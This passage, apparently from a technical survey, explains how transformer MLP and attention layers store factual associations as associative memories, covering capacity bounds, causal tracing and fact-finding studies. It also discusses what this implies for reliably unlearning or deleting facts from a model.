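Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of fact $i$, and $h$ is a polynomial. Each answer's weight in the blend depends on how strongly the neuron matches that fact's key. No single output vector would be of any use for recalling a fact, because it mixes $N$ answers. But when the key for France arrives, the neurons whose blends contain a lot of "Paris" tend to be the ones that respond, so their contributions to "Paris" add up. Their contributions to other answers have mixed signs and largely cancel out. With enough neurons,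 the output comes close to

$$\sum_{i} v_i\, (k_i \cdot x)^r,$$

a kernel memory that raises overlaps to a power $r$. (The full proof uses a more elaborate version of this construction.)

For an MLP with $m$ neurons and keys and values of $d$ components, the theorem requires $md$ to exceed the number of facts $N$ times some power of $\log N$. The MLP can therefore store a number of facts nearly proportional to its $2md$ weights, whereas storing one fact per neuron would limit it to $m$ facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained small MLPs on random associations, $md$ had to grow in proportion to $N \log N$.

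However, the proven guarantee falls short of the theoretical optimum by a factor of about $(\log N)^{11}$, according to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). For $N = 10{,}000$ facts, ignoring constants, that factor is about 40 billion. The construction works much better in practice than this suggests, but the proof alone cannot explain why real models store facts so efficiently.

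### A simpler construction with a better guarantee

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, close most of this gap. ("Hebbian" refers to the kind of learning rule from neuroscience that led Anderson to the sum of outer products.) To explain their construction, we split an MLP into two steps. The first turns the input $x$ into a list of $m$ activations, $\phi(x)$. The second multiplies this list by a matrix $B$, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. So the second step is an ordinary linear memory whose keys are the activations $\phi(k_i)$, which have $m$ components instead of $d$.

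Garcia and colleagues fill this memory in the usual way:

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top.$$

They use a gated MLP, a design common in current language models, in which each neuron takes the dot product of the input with each of two vectors and multiplies the results. Their version uses random vectors and omits the non-linear function that real models apply to one of the dot products. The dot product of two keys' activations then approximates the square of the dot product of the keys themselves, so the MLP works as a kernel memory.

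For random keys and values, they prove that the smallest margin of any fact satisfies

$$\text{margin} \;\geq\; 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{N \log N}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the second term limits the crosstalk. The formula closely resembles the one for a linear memory, where the noise in a score has a variance of about $N/d^2$. Here the keys have $m$ components, so $md$ takes the place of $d^2$.

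The margin is certain to be positive once $md$ exceeds $C^2 N \log N$. The number of weights $P$ is proportional to $md$, so the capacity is

$$N = \Theta\!\left(\frac{P}{\log P}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow at the same rate. No design can improve on this by more than a constant factor if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because the answers themselves contain about $N \log N$ bits. The result does count weights of unlimited precision. At limited precision, the construction needs more bits in total, by another logarithmic factor.

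The keys in real models are not random, and Garcia and colleagues extend the bound to cover clustered keys. The required number of weights rises with the square of a penalty for overlap between keys, so doubling the overlap quadruples the number of weights the layer needs, all else equal.

MLPs trained by gradient descent still need fewer weights to store the same facts than any MLP constructed by hand. The best construction by Garcia and colleagues, which calculates all its matrices from the facts instead of choosing some at random, needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP. Nichani and colleagues' construction needs 10 to 104 times as many as Garcia and colleagues' best one.

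### Rewriting any MLP as a memory

Garcia and colleagues also prove an identity that applies to trained MLPs. Take $N$ inputs $x_i$, let $y_i$ be the MLP's output for each, and measure how the activations vary together across these inputs:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(x_i)\, \phi(x_i)^\top.$$

If $S$ has an inverse, then for every input $z$

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, K(x_i, z), \qquad K(x, z) = \phi(x)^\top S^{-1} \phi(z).$$

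The right-hand side is a kernel memory that stores each output $y_i$ under the input $x_i$. The identity holds because $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, so the sum equals $B S S^{-1} \phi(z) = B\phi(z)$. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$, known as whitening, discounts activation patterns that many inputs share.

The identity is exact. It holds for any MLP, trained or untrained, and for any set of inputs for which $S$ has an inverse. So it shows that an MLP has the form of an associative memory, but not which facts training stored there.

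Writing the layer as a sum of one term per fact does not provide a way to delete facts. If we subtract the term for fact $j$, the output at that fact's key becomes $(1 - s_j)\, y_j$, where $s_j = K(x_j, x_j)/N$. The average of $s_j$ over all facts is $m/N$, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $N$ is the number of facts. With ten times as many facts as neurons, the subtraction shrinks the output by only about a tenth on average, because most of the output at a fact's key comes from other facts' terms. The output's direction does not change, so every score shrinks by the same proportion and the layer still ranks the same answer first.

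### Why noisy queries need a wide margin

Within a transformer, an MLP rarely receives a fact's exact key. If an attention head puts 90% of its share on "France", the other 10% brings in something else. Suppose that this shifts the input by a distance $\varepsilon$, and that the MLP's output can move at most $L$ times as far as its input. The margin between the right answer $v_i$ and a rival $v_j$ can then shrink by up to

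$$L\, \varepsilon\, \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert.$$

A fact is safe from this noise only if its margin is larger than that.

Garcia and colleagues tested fact-storing MLPs inside a one-layer transformer. Each prompt hid a key among meaningless tokens, and the model had to find the key and return its value. Given exact keys, an MLP recalled every fact once its smallest margin was above zero, but the full transformer became accurate only when the margin was well above zero. The worst-case noise also increased with the number of meaningless tokens.

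A wider margin reduces capacity. Raising the guaranteed margin from zero to a half takes four times as many weights, by the bound above. This changes only the constant, so capacity still grows at the optimal rate if the noise stays within a limit. Dugan and colleagues had already found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP can store and how well a transformer can use them.

Within some range of margins, therefore, the weights hold a fact but the model can't reliably retrieve it. An unlearning method that moved hazardous facts into this range would lower the model's test scores while leaving the facts in the weights. A cleaner query or a slightly larger margin might then make them retrievable again.

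### Bits per parameter

Experiments are needed to show how close real transformers come to the theoretical limits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on made-up biographies of up to 10 million people, with details such as date of birth, university and employer. Because the details are random, Allen-Zhu and Li know exactly how much information they contain, about 48 bits per person excluding the name. They then calculated how many bits a model must hold to predict the names and details as well as it does, ignoring how well it predicts the surrounding wording.

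The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, one person's details take about 24 parameters. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, enough at that rate to store 64 people's details. After some fine-tuning, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

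Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on this knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. So small changes to every weight at once can leave the facts intact.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization more broadly, by counting how many bits a model's predictions save when encoding a text. Some of that saving would come from general patterns, such as the rules of arithmetic, so they trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no such patterns. The models memorized about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

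*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the results measure different things. A model has to recall a random string only in the form it was trained on, but it has to recall a fact even when the prompt is reworded, which may explain why the figure for facts is lower. The figure from Allen-Zhu and Li is more relevant to removing facts.

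A model trained on ordinary web text probably stores facts at a lower rate than either figure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data in which one in eight tokens came from useful biographies and the rest were junk. The models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

### What spreading does to deletion

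The capacity theorems show that an MLP can store far more facts by spreading them across its neurons, but not that pretrained language models do this. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer. The evidence for pretrained models is less direct. Hundreds of neurons respond to a typical input, and silencing the few most important ones leaves most of a fact's probability intact. Spreading facts across neurons would explain both observations, but so would storing several separate copies of each fact in different layers. Some facts may also be more spread out than others. If single neurons do hold very common patterns, the capital of France could be easier to locate than an obscure result in virology.

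If facts are spread out, it is harder to ensure that a deleted fact's key overlaps little with the keys of facts to be kept. The relevant overlap is now between lists of activations, which can overlap even when the original keys do not. In a ReLU layer with random weights, two keys at right angles produce activations with an overlap of about 0.32, because no activation is negative. Blanking out one would remove about 10% of the other's signal, far more than the 0.1% for random keys in a linear memory. Whitening can remove much of this shared part, but it can't separate facts whose activations are similar because the facts are related. Dai and colleagues found that two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, against 0.09 for facts with different relations. Removing a hazardous fact would therefore be most likely to damage legitimate facts of the same kind.

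Spreading also means that an association can be located in a layer but not in particular neurons. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer help store every fact, silencing one removes roughly a four-thousandth of each fact. Silencing a random half increases crosstalk relative to the signal by about 41%, and the facts with the narrowest margins fail, whether or not they were the intended targets.

Yet a fact spread across many neurons can still have an exact location in the weights. In Garcia and colleagues' simplest construction, each fact is one outer product, $v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top$. It involves every neuron, but anyone who knows the key and the value can subtract it. Because the input vectors are random and contain no facts, subtracting it leaves exactly the MLP that would have existed without that fact. As with linear memories, more efficient constructions and ordinary training lose this property.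 In a trained model, a developer would have to look for a direction in a weight matrix rather than a group of neurons, and removing that direction might still leave traces of the fact elsewhere in the layer.

Removing a fact from the MLP layers might leave it elsewhere in the model. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models without MLP layers. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so their attention layers must be able to hold facts too.

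## Attention as a second kind of memory

Researchers call attention an associative memory for two reasons. While a model reads a prompt, attention looks up information from earlier in that prompt, and this memory lasts only as long as the prompt. Attention's weight matrices can also store associations learned in training, which persist across prompts. Unlearning has to address these learned associations.

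### Looking things up in the prompt

An attention head chooses where to read by comparing vectors. One weight matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query, $q$. Two others turn the stream at every position $j$ into a key, $p_j$, and a value. These are attention's own keys and values, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, and they are not the keys and values of stored facts. The head gives position $j$ the share

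$$a_j = \frac{\exp(\beta\, p_j \cdot q)}{\sum_l \exp(\beta\, p_l \cdot q)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of components in $q$. It then adds up the values in proportion to their shares, and an output matrix turns the total into what the head adds to the stream.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, arrived at the same formula from Hopfield's network, whose state settles into a stored pattern. Their version stores patterns $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ and gives every state $q$ an energy:

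$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_j \exp(\beta\, p_j \cdot q) + \frac{1}{2}\, q \cdot q + \text{constant}.$$

The first term falls as $q$ comes to match a stored pattern, and the second keeps $q$ from growing without limit. The gradient of this energy is $q - \sum_j a_j p_j$, with the same shares $a_j$ as above. One full step downhill therefore replaces $q$ with

$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_j a_j\, p_j.$$

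Attention performs this one step, except that it adds up values instead of the network's patterns. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out that the match is exact for a single head whose projection matrices leave their inputs unchanged. In a real head, these matrices let attention search by one feature and return another.

Suppose a prompt mentions France, Poland and Japan, and their attention keys are the vectors from the three-capital example. A query identical to Poland's key has an overlap of 0.6 with France's key, 1 with Poland's and 0.8 with Japan's. With $\beta = 1$, France gets 27% of the attention, Poland 40% and Japan 33%, so the head returns a blend. With $\beta = 20$, Poland gets 98%. A trained model can't change $\beta$, but longer queries and keys have the same effect. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the error in retrieving a pattern shrinks exponentially as the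 gap grows between its overlap with itself and its largest overlap with another pattern.

Many attention heads in trained models blend information from many positions. Ramsauer and colleagues measured this in BERT models by counting how many positions it took to make up 90% of a head's attention. In the lower layers, it typically took more than half of all positions for many heads. In the last layers, it took between 1/32 and 1/8 of them for most heads.

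The exponential kernel's high capacity therefore applies to the number of positions a head can tell apart, not the number of facts a model has learned. A model whose knowledge of France's capital had been completely removed could still copy "Paris" from a document in its prompt. But the same formula can also produce a permanent memory, as in a layer Ramsauer and colleagues built whose stored patterns are trained weights.

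### Associations in attention's weights

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) showed that training can write associations into attention's matrices as sums of outer products. It used small transformers trained on sequences of characters. Most characters followed the statistics of Shakespeare's text, but each sequence also had a few trigger characters, each with the same successor throughout that sequence. To predict the successor, a model has to find the trigger's earlier appearance and copy what came next. A pair of attention heads in successive layers can do this, a mechanism called an induction head. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, two-layer models predicted over 99% of these successors and one-layer models about 55%.

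To see what the matrices learned, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model and froze some of its parts at random values, including the value matrices. During training, the output matrix of the second attention layer came to resemble

$$W_O = \sum_k u_k\, (W_V e_k)^\top.$$

Here $e_k$ is the input vector for character $k$, $u_k$ is its output vector, and $W_V$ is the frozen value matrix. This is an associative memory, but it holds a rule for copying characters. A simplified MLP layer learned the fixed Shakespeare statistics, which are the closest thing in this experiment to facts about the world. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) builds the same division into its model, with an induction head for the prompt and a feed-forward network for knowledge from pretraining.

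When the triggers were the same in every training sequence, the second attention head learned to respond only to those characters, so its weights held a permanent record of what to look up.

Attention can also hold the answers. Nichani and colleagues prove this for a task in which a subject and a relation appear among meaningless tokens, and a one-layer transformer must supply the answer. In their design without an MLP, the query and key matrices make each head attend to its own group of subjects and relations. The value and output matrices together approximate

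$$W_O W_V \propto \sum_{z} \sum_{a \in A_z} v_a\, k_z^\top,$$

where $z$ runs over the head's subjects and relations, and $A_z$ is the set of all answers that go with $z$. So "France" calls up every answer about France, perhaps "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" calls up "Paris", "Warsaw" and "Tokyo". Ignoring crosstalk, "Paris" scores 2 and everything else scores 1.

This way of storing facts complicates deletion, because no single outer product represents the triple (France, capital, Paris). If a developer subtracts the link from "France" to "Paris", "Paris" only ties with the other capitals. But the weights still list it as a capital and no longer connect it to any country, so anyone who reads them can work out the answer by elimination. Removing the fact requires subtracting the link from "capital" to "Paris" as well. In a real model, the link from "France" to "Paris" might also help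 to answer a question about France's largest city, and the deletion would damage that fact too. (Nichani and colleagues avoid this overlap by giving each relation its own set of answers.)

*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) gives an even stranger example. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The table shows what one head's value and output matrices contribute to each answer.

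| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head attends equally to the person and the relation, so an answer's score is the average of two rows. For Colin's place of birth, Malaysia scores 2 and Singapore 1. The head gets all six facts right, including both facts about Astrid, although Astrid's row contains only zeros. The relation rows supply default answers, which are correct for Astrid. Someone trying to remove Astrid's birthplace would therefore find nothing to remove in Astrid's row.

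Wong also trained tiny attention-only layers on random databases, in 3,947 pairings. Enlarging the value and output matrices generally improved accuracy more than enlarging the query and key matrices, which mainly select what to read. Wong estimates the rank of each layer and database, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains. As with linear memories, ranking the right answer first took far less capacity than giving it a wide margin. Layers of rank up to 10 could put the right answers first for databases of rank 80, but when Wong required the right answer to have a probability of at least 95%, layers could handle only databases of about one to two times their rank.

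### Attention, MLP or both

Nichani and colleagues have a second design for the same task, in which the MLP stores everything. Attention then only picks out the subject and the relation and passes on the sum of their vectors, which the MLP maps to the answer. Let there be $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, with one fact for each pair and at most $D$ possible answers per relation. For $H$ heads of dimension $d_h$, a stream of dimension $d$ and an MLP with $m$ neurons, the main conditions for perfect accuracy are, up to logarithmic factors,

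$$\text{attention only:} \quad H d_h \gtrsim S + R, \quad d \gtrsim \max(R, D),$$

$$\text{with an MLP:} \quad H d_h \gtrsim S + R, \quad m d \gtrsim S R.$$

Either design can answer every question, so the architecture doesn't determine where a fact must be stored, but the sizes they need can differ. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 100 possible answers per relation, there are 10,000 facts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attention-only design needs $H d_h d$ to be about 101,000, while the MLP needs $md$ to be about 10,000. Attention is about as efficient as the MLP only when there are at least as many relations as possible answers per relation. This may be one reason for trained models to favor MLPs, though the theorem is only about what is possible, not what training will do.

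In experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with fewer MLP parameters could still answer almost perfectly if they had more attention parameters. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameter count. Nichani and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can store facts in its MLP and attention parameters at the same time.

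They also prove that when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified attention layer goes through a stage during training in which it answers from the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France, it gives a random country's capital. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at the level of guessing among all answers. It then stayed for a while at $\log 8$, the level of guessing among the eight answers that fit the relation, before falling to zero. A standard softmax head also went through this stage.

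Unlearning might therefore remove a model's information about a subject but leave its information about the relation. The model would then give wrong capitals, and would score at chance on a multiple-choice test if all the options were capitals. It would still have less to relearn than a model that had never learned what a capital is.

### Early attention in Qwen models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that pretrained models differ in where they recall facts. They compared 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models could recall. They added noise to the subject's vectors, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original output of one attention or MLP layer at the subject's last token and measured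 how far the answer's probability recovered. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect.

A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the activations but left one module corrupted at the layer where its effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery this prevented.

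| Model | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so they ran a third test that set a module's output to zero in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models, but the count does not directly measure recall of the tested fact.

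The pattern also has exceptions. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the third test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. MLP size, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size did not explain the differences between model families.

### Carrying a fact or storing it

Blocking a component can't show by itself that the component stores a fact, because recall can also stop when the blocked component only carries information to where the fact is stored. Nichani and colleagues' two designs show this, since we know where the facts are stored in each. In the design with an MLP, attention stores no answers, but blocking it stops recall completely because the MLP no longer receives the subject and the relation. Blocking attention also stops recall in the attention-only design, where attention does store the facts.

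Restoring an activation has the same weakness. After Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject, restoring an early head's original output could bring back a clean copy of the subject's identity, which later MLP layers could use to find the answer. Early attention might do this by joining the parts of a name, such as "Michael" and "Jordan". Choe and colleagues repeated the test with single-token subjects, and the Qwen pattern remained, which counts against that explanation. But a head can also read from its own position, so it may still carry only the subject's identity.

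A test that blocks one layer at a time can also miss a place where a fact is stored. If two layers each hold enough of the fact to produce the answer, blocking either one alone has little effect on the answer.

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, swapped attention's values between pairs of equal-length prompts in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. When they swapped only the values, the models tended to answer as if given the other prompt. Dinh and colleagues conclude that attention's values store the content of a memory. However, both prompts went through the same value matrix, and the swap moved vectors that the model had computed from the other prompt. The result shows that these vectors carry information that determines the answer, but not whether attention's weights supplied the answer or an MLP added it later.

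In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited facts by writing new associations into both MLP and attention output matrices. They set attention's part of the edit according to its share of the total effect in restoration tests, which was 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. After 500 edits on one benchmark, Qwen produced the new answer 92.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% under MEMIT, a method that edits only MLPs. Mistral produced it 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.6% under MEMIT.

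Liu and colleagues argue that editing only the MLPs leaves outdated knowledge in attention. Their results are consistent with this, but the gains are small, and the benchmark measures whether the new answer appears, not whether the old one is still retrievable. An edit could also write a new association into attention even if the old one was never stored there.

Changes to attention can improve an edit without adding any facts to it. In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) edited a model's MLPs with MEMIT and then added small corrections to selected attention heads. Some measures improved by more than 10%. Tamayo and colleagues suggest that the corrections help the model use the knowledge already inserted, rather than inserting it again. The gains that Liu and colleagues report could have a similar cause.

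### Context that calls up the wrong fact

Because attention gathers cues from the whole prompt, other words in it can cause a model to recall the wrong answer. GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but if the prompt first says that the tower is not in Chicago, it answers "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, found similar errors in Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, using a dataset of 21,919 facts. In one test, telling a model not to think of a particular wrong answer made it more likely to rank that answer above the right one, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. Words related to the wrong answer could have the same effect, so the models were not merely copying. For example, "France" led one model to answer "French".

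Jiang and colleagues partly explain this with a one-layer transformer. Its attention averages the tokens in the prompt, and its value matrix maps the average to an answer. The matrix does this through outer products that link each answer to the tokens that tend to accompany it. Replacing the trained value matrix with one built from these outer products did not reduce accuracy significantly. In such a memory, tokens that usually accompany another answer raise that answer's score, even if the sentence negates that answer.

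A wrong answer can therefore come from the prompt while the fact remains intact in the weights. Context can also improve recall, as Jiang and colleagues found when they added sentences containing the right answer's words. It may be able to bring back a suppressed fact in the same way. In the three-capital example, Warsaw trailed Tokyo by only 0.1 after the partial subtraction, so even weak cues could restore it. A fair test would give the same cues to a model that never learned the fact, because a strong enough hint can produce the answer from any model.

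### What remains if only the MLPs are clean

Suppose that attention supplies 30% of Warsaw's score and the MLPs supply the rest, and that a developer removes the MLP part completely. Warsaw's score falls from 1 to 0.3, well below Tokyo's 0.8, and the model appears to have forgotten the fact. But an increase of just over 0.5 would restore the answer, compared with just over 0.8 if nothing remained. The 30% comes from Liu and colleagues' figure for Qwen, which measures attention's effect on recall, so the amount attention stores could be much smaller or even zero. For Mistral, the same measure gives only 10%.

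Even if attention stores no answers, its query and key matrices may have learned to pick out the relevant subjects and relations, as they learned the triggers in Bietti and colleagues' experiment. The model would then differ from one that had never seen the data, even though these matrices would not reveal the answer. It could also relearn the facts faster, because it would need to restore only what the MLP had contributed.

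Removing facts from attention as well can harm other abilities, because the output matrices that might hold facts also help the model copy information from its prompt. If a developer can't isolate the unwanted associations and instead erases whatever a key returns, the model may become worse at using documents in the prompt.

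## How a fact is assembled across layers

In a memory with a single matrix, recall takes one multiplication. A transformer has dozens of layers, and experiments on trained models show that several layers take part in recalling even a simple fact. Anyone who wants to delete the fact has to know which layers are involved and whether others could produce the answer without them.

### Causal tracing

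Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the restoration test that Choe and colleagues ran on 17 models, calling it causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They compared a corrupted run, in which they added noise to the subject, with a restored run, in which they kept the noise but set one activation back to its normal value.

The effect of that activation on the answer $o$ is

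$$P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, adding noise to the subject's token embeddings reduced the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

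Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring it at higher layers still recovered the correct answer. So the middle MLP layers add information to the subject's representation that recall needs, and the stream at higher layers already contains it.

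Based on this, they proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts at the subject's last token, and they conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact. Their measurements suggest that training spreads each fact across several layers. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect, and the 6.6-point effect came from restoring ten consecutive layers together. If one layer usually supplied the whole fact, restoring that layer alone should have brought back the answer.

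An earlier token in a subject's name can matter more than the last one. To recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the model relied on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, it relied mainly on "Madame", so its correct answer may have been an educated guess.

### From a name to one answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information flows from the subject to the prediction in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their results, together with later work on how models combine the parts of a name, support a three-stage account. Early layers combine information from the subject's tokens at the position of its last token. MLP layers then add many of the subject's attributes at that position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute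 that completes the prompt.

To find out when information reaches the end of the prompt, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen tokens across several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information from the subject.

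"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" studies enrichment, the build-up of information about a subject, by scoring vocabulary tokens against the residual stream at the subject's last token and taking the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Silencing ten early MLP layers in a row reduced this share by about 88%, while silencing attention reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is rough, since a word can appear in an article about the subject without being a fact about it.

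The model assembles much of a fact without information about which relation the prompt asks for. In "France has the capital", the tokens for the relation come after "France", so they can't influence the vectors at "France". The key for France's capital may therefore also be the key for its currency and language, in which case erasing it would damage all three facts.

For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the right answer was the top-scoring token in the output that at least one attention layer added to the last position. MLP layers did this for 31.3%. When attention extracted an answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. The enriched subject vector contains the answer among many other things, and the attention heads promote it.

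Some of these attention heads may also store the fact. Geva and colleagues multiplied the heads' value and output matrices to see which tokens each subject token promotes. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the correct answer among its top ten tokens. This is more direct evidence than the blocking tests that attention heads' parameters store facts. However, the analysis uses the subject's raw token vectors, while heads in the running model receive vectors already enriched by earlier layers.

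### The athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how MLP layers perform the enrichment, using only facts about which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the open model Pythia 2.8B assigned the correct sport a probability above 50%.

The team reduced the model to three parts. For an athlete with a two-token name, attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position. The residual stream there becomes roughly the sum of one vector for each name. Five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, turn this sum into a representation of the athlete from which a linear map can read the sport. An attention head in layer 16 then extracts the sport. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights,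 accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. With all the simplifications applied, the model was right about 86% of the time.

Adding up the names creates a problem for the lookup. If $x$ is the summed vector for a name, then

$$x_{\text{Michael Jordan}} + x_{\text{Tim Duncan}} = x_{\text{Michael Duncan}} + x_{\text{Tim Jordan}}.$$

Suppose a neuron responds when its match with the input exceeds a threshold, and that it responds to both basketball players. The matches on the left then add up to more than twice the threshold. The matches for the names on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too. A neuron that reads the summed names directly therefore can't respond to both players without also responding to somebody else.

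A model could get around this in a single step if many neurons each responded to a different set of athletes, so that their errors cancelled out. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind tested this idea and found three results against it:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers made the model worse, so later layers depend on what earlier ones produce.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. If neurons simply recognized the name and supplied everything known about him, they should have been the same.
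- For the median athlete, only about 23% of the response to the full name, beyond what its separate parts explained, came from neurons that both detected the combination and passed their output directly to the extraction head.

The team also found mixed evidence that the early layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers then look up. The MLP layers removed 60% to 70% of the additive structure of names, compared with 20% to 40% for layers with randomly shuffled weights. But if the early layers only scrambled names, a probe should not be able to read the sport until the lookup begins. A probe on the summed token vectors, before any of the five layers had run, was already right about 50% of the time, where chance is 33%, so those vectors contain some information about an athlete's sport. The probe's accuracy then improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer.

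One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognizable role, responding more to baseball players than to other athletes. Holding it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The probability the model gave the right answer typically fell from about 85% to 75%, so even this neuron was far from essential. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External links".

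The team concluded that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. There may be little to find at the level of neurons, because knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's, so training has no general rule to build tidy intermediate steps from. The study still narrowed the search from the whole model to five MLP layers at one token. A developer who wanted to delete an athlete's sport would know roughly where to edit the model but not what to change.

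### Reading an answer with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations, everything the model does after enrichment comes close to one linear map. If $s$ is the stream at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, then

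$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

The matrix $W$ describes how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The constant $b$ comes from the same examples, and $\beta$ corrects the scale.

For 48% of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The method worked much less well when applied to the subject's initial token vector, which is further evidence that the layers in between add the information. For some relations, the maps failed almost completely. No linear method tested matched GPT-J on more than 6% of company chief executives, even though the model could name 69 of them correctly.

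*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* offers an explanation for these differences. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps matched OLMo-3-7B on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then measured what the model was likely to say about each subject after the phrase "is known for", which names no relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. The maps seem to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. Relations with only a few possible answers are a partial exception, because a map can do well by choosing among those few.

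*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps. In its single-layer model, the subject's vector contains a blend of all its answers, and a small MLP uses the relation to select one. Clearing this MLP would disrupt the selection but leave the answers in the subject's vector. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that in pretrained models, lookups in the early and middle layers produce this blended vector, so the two accounts may describe successive stages.

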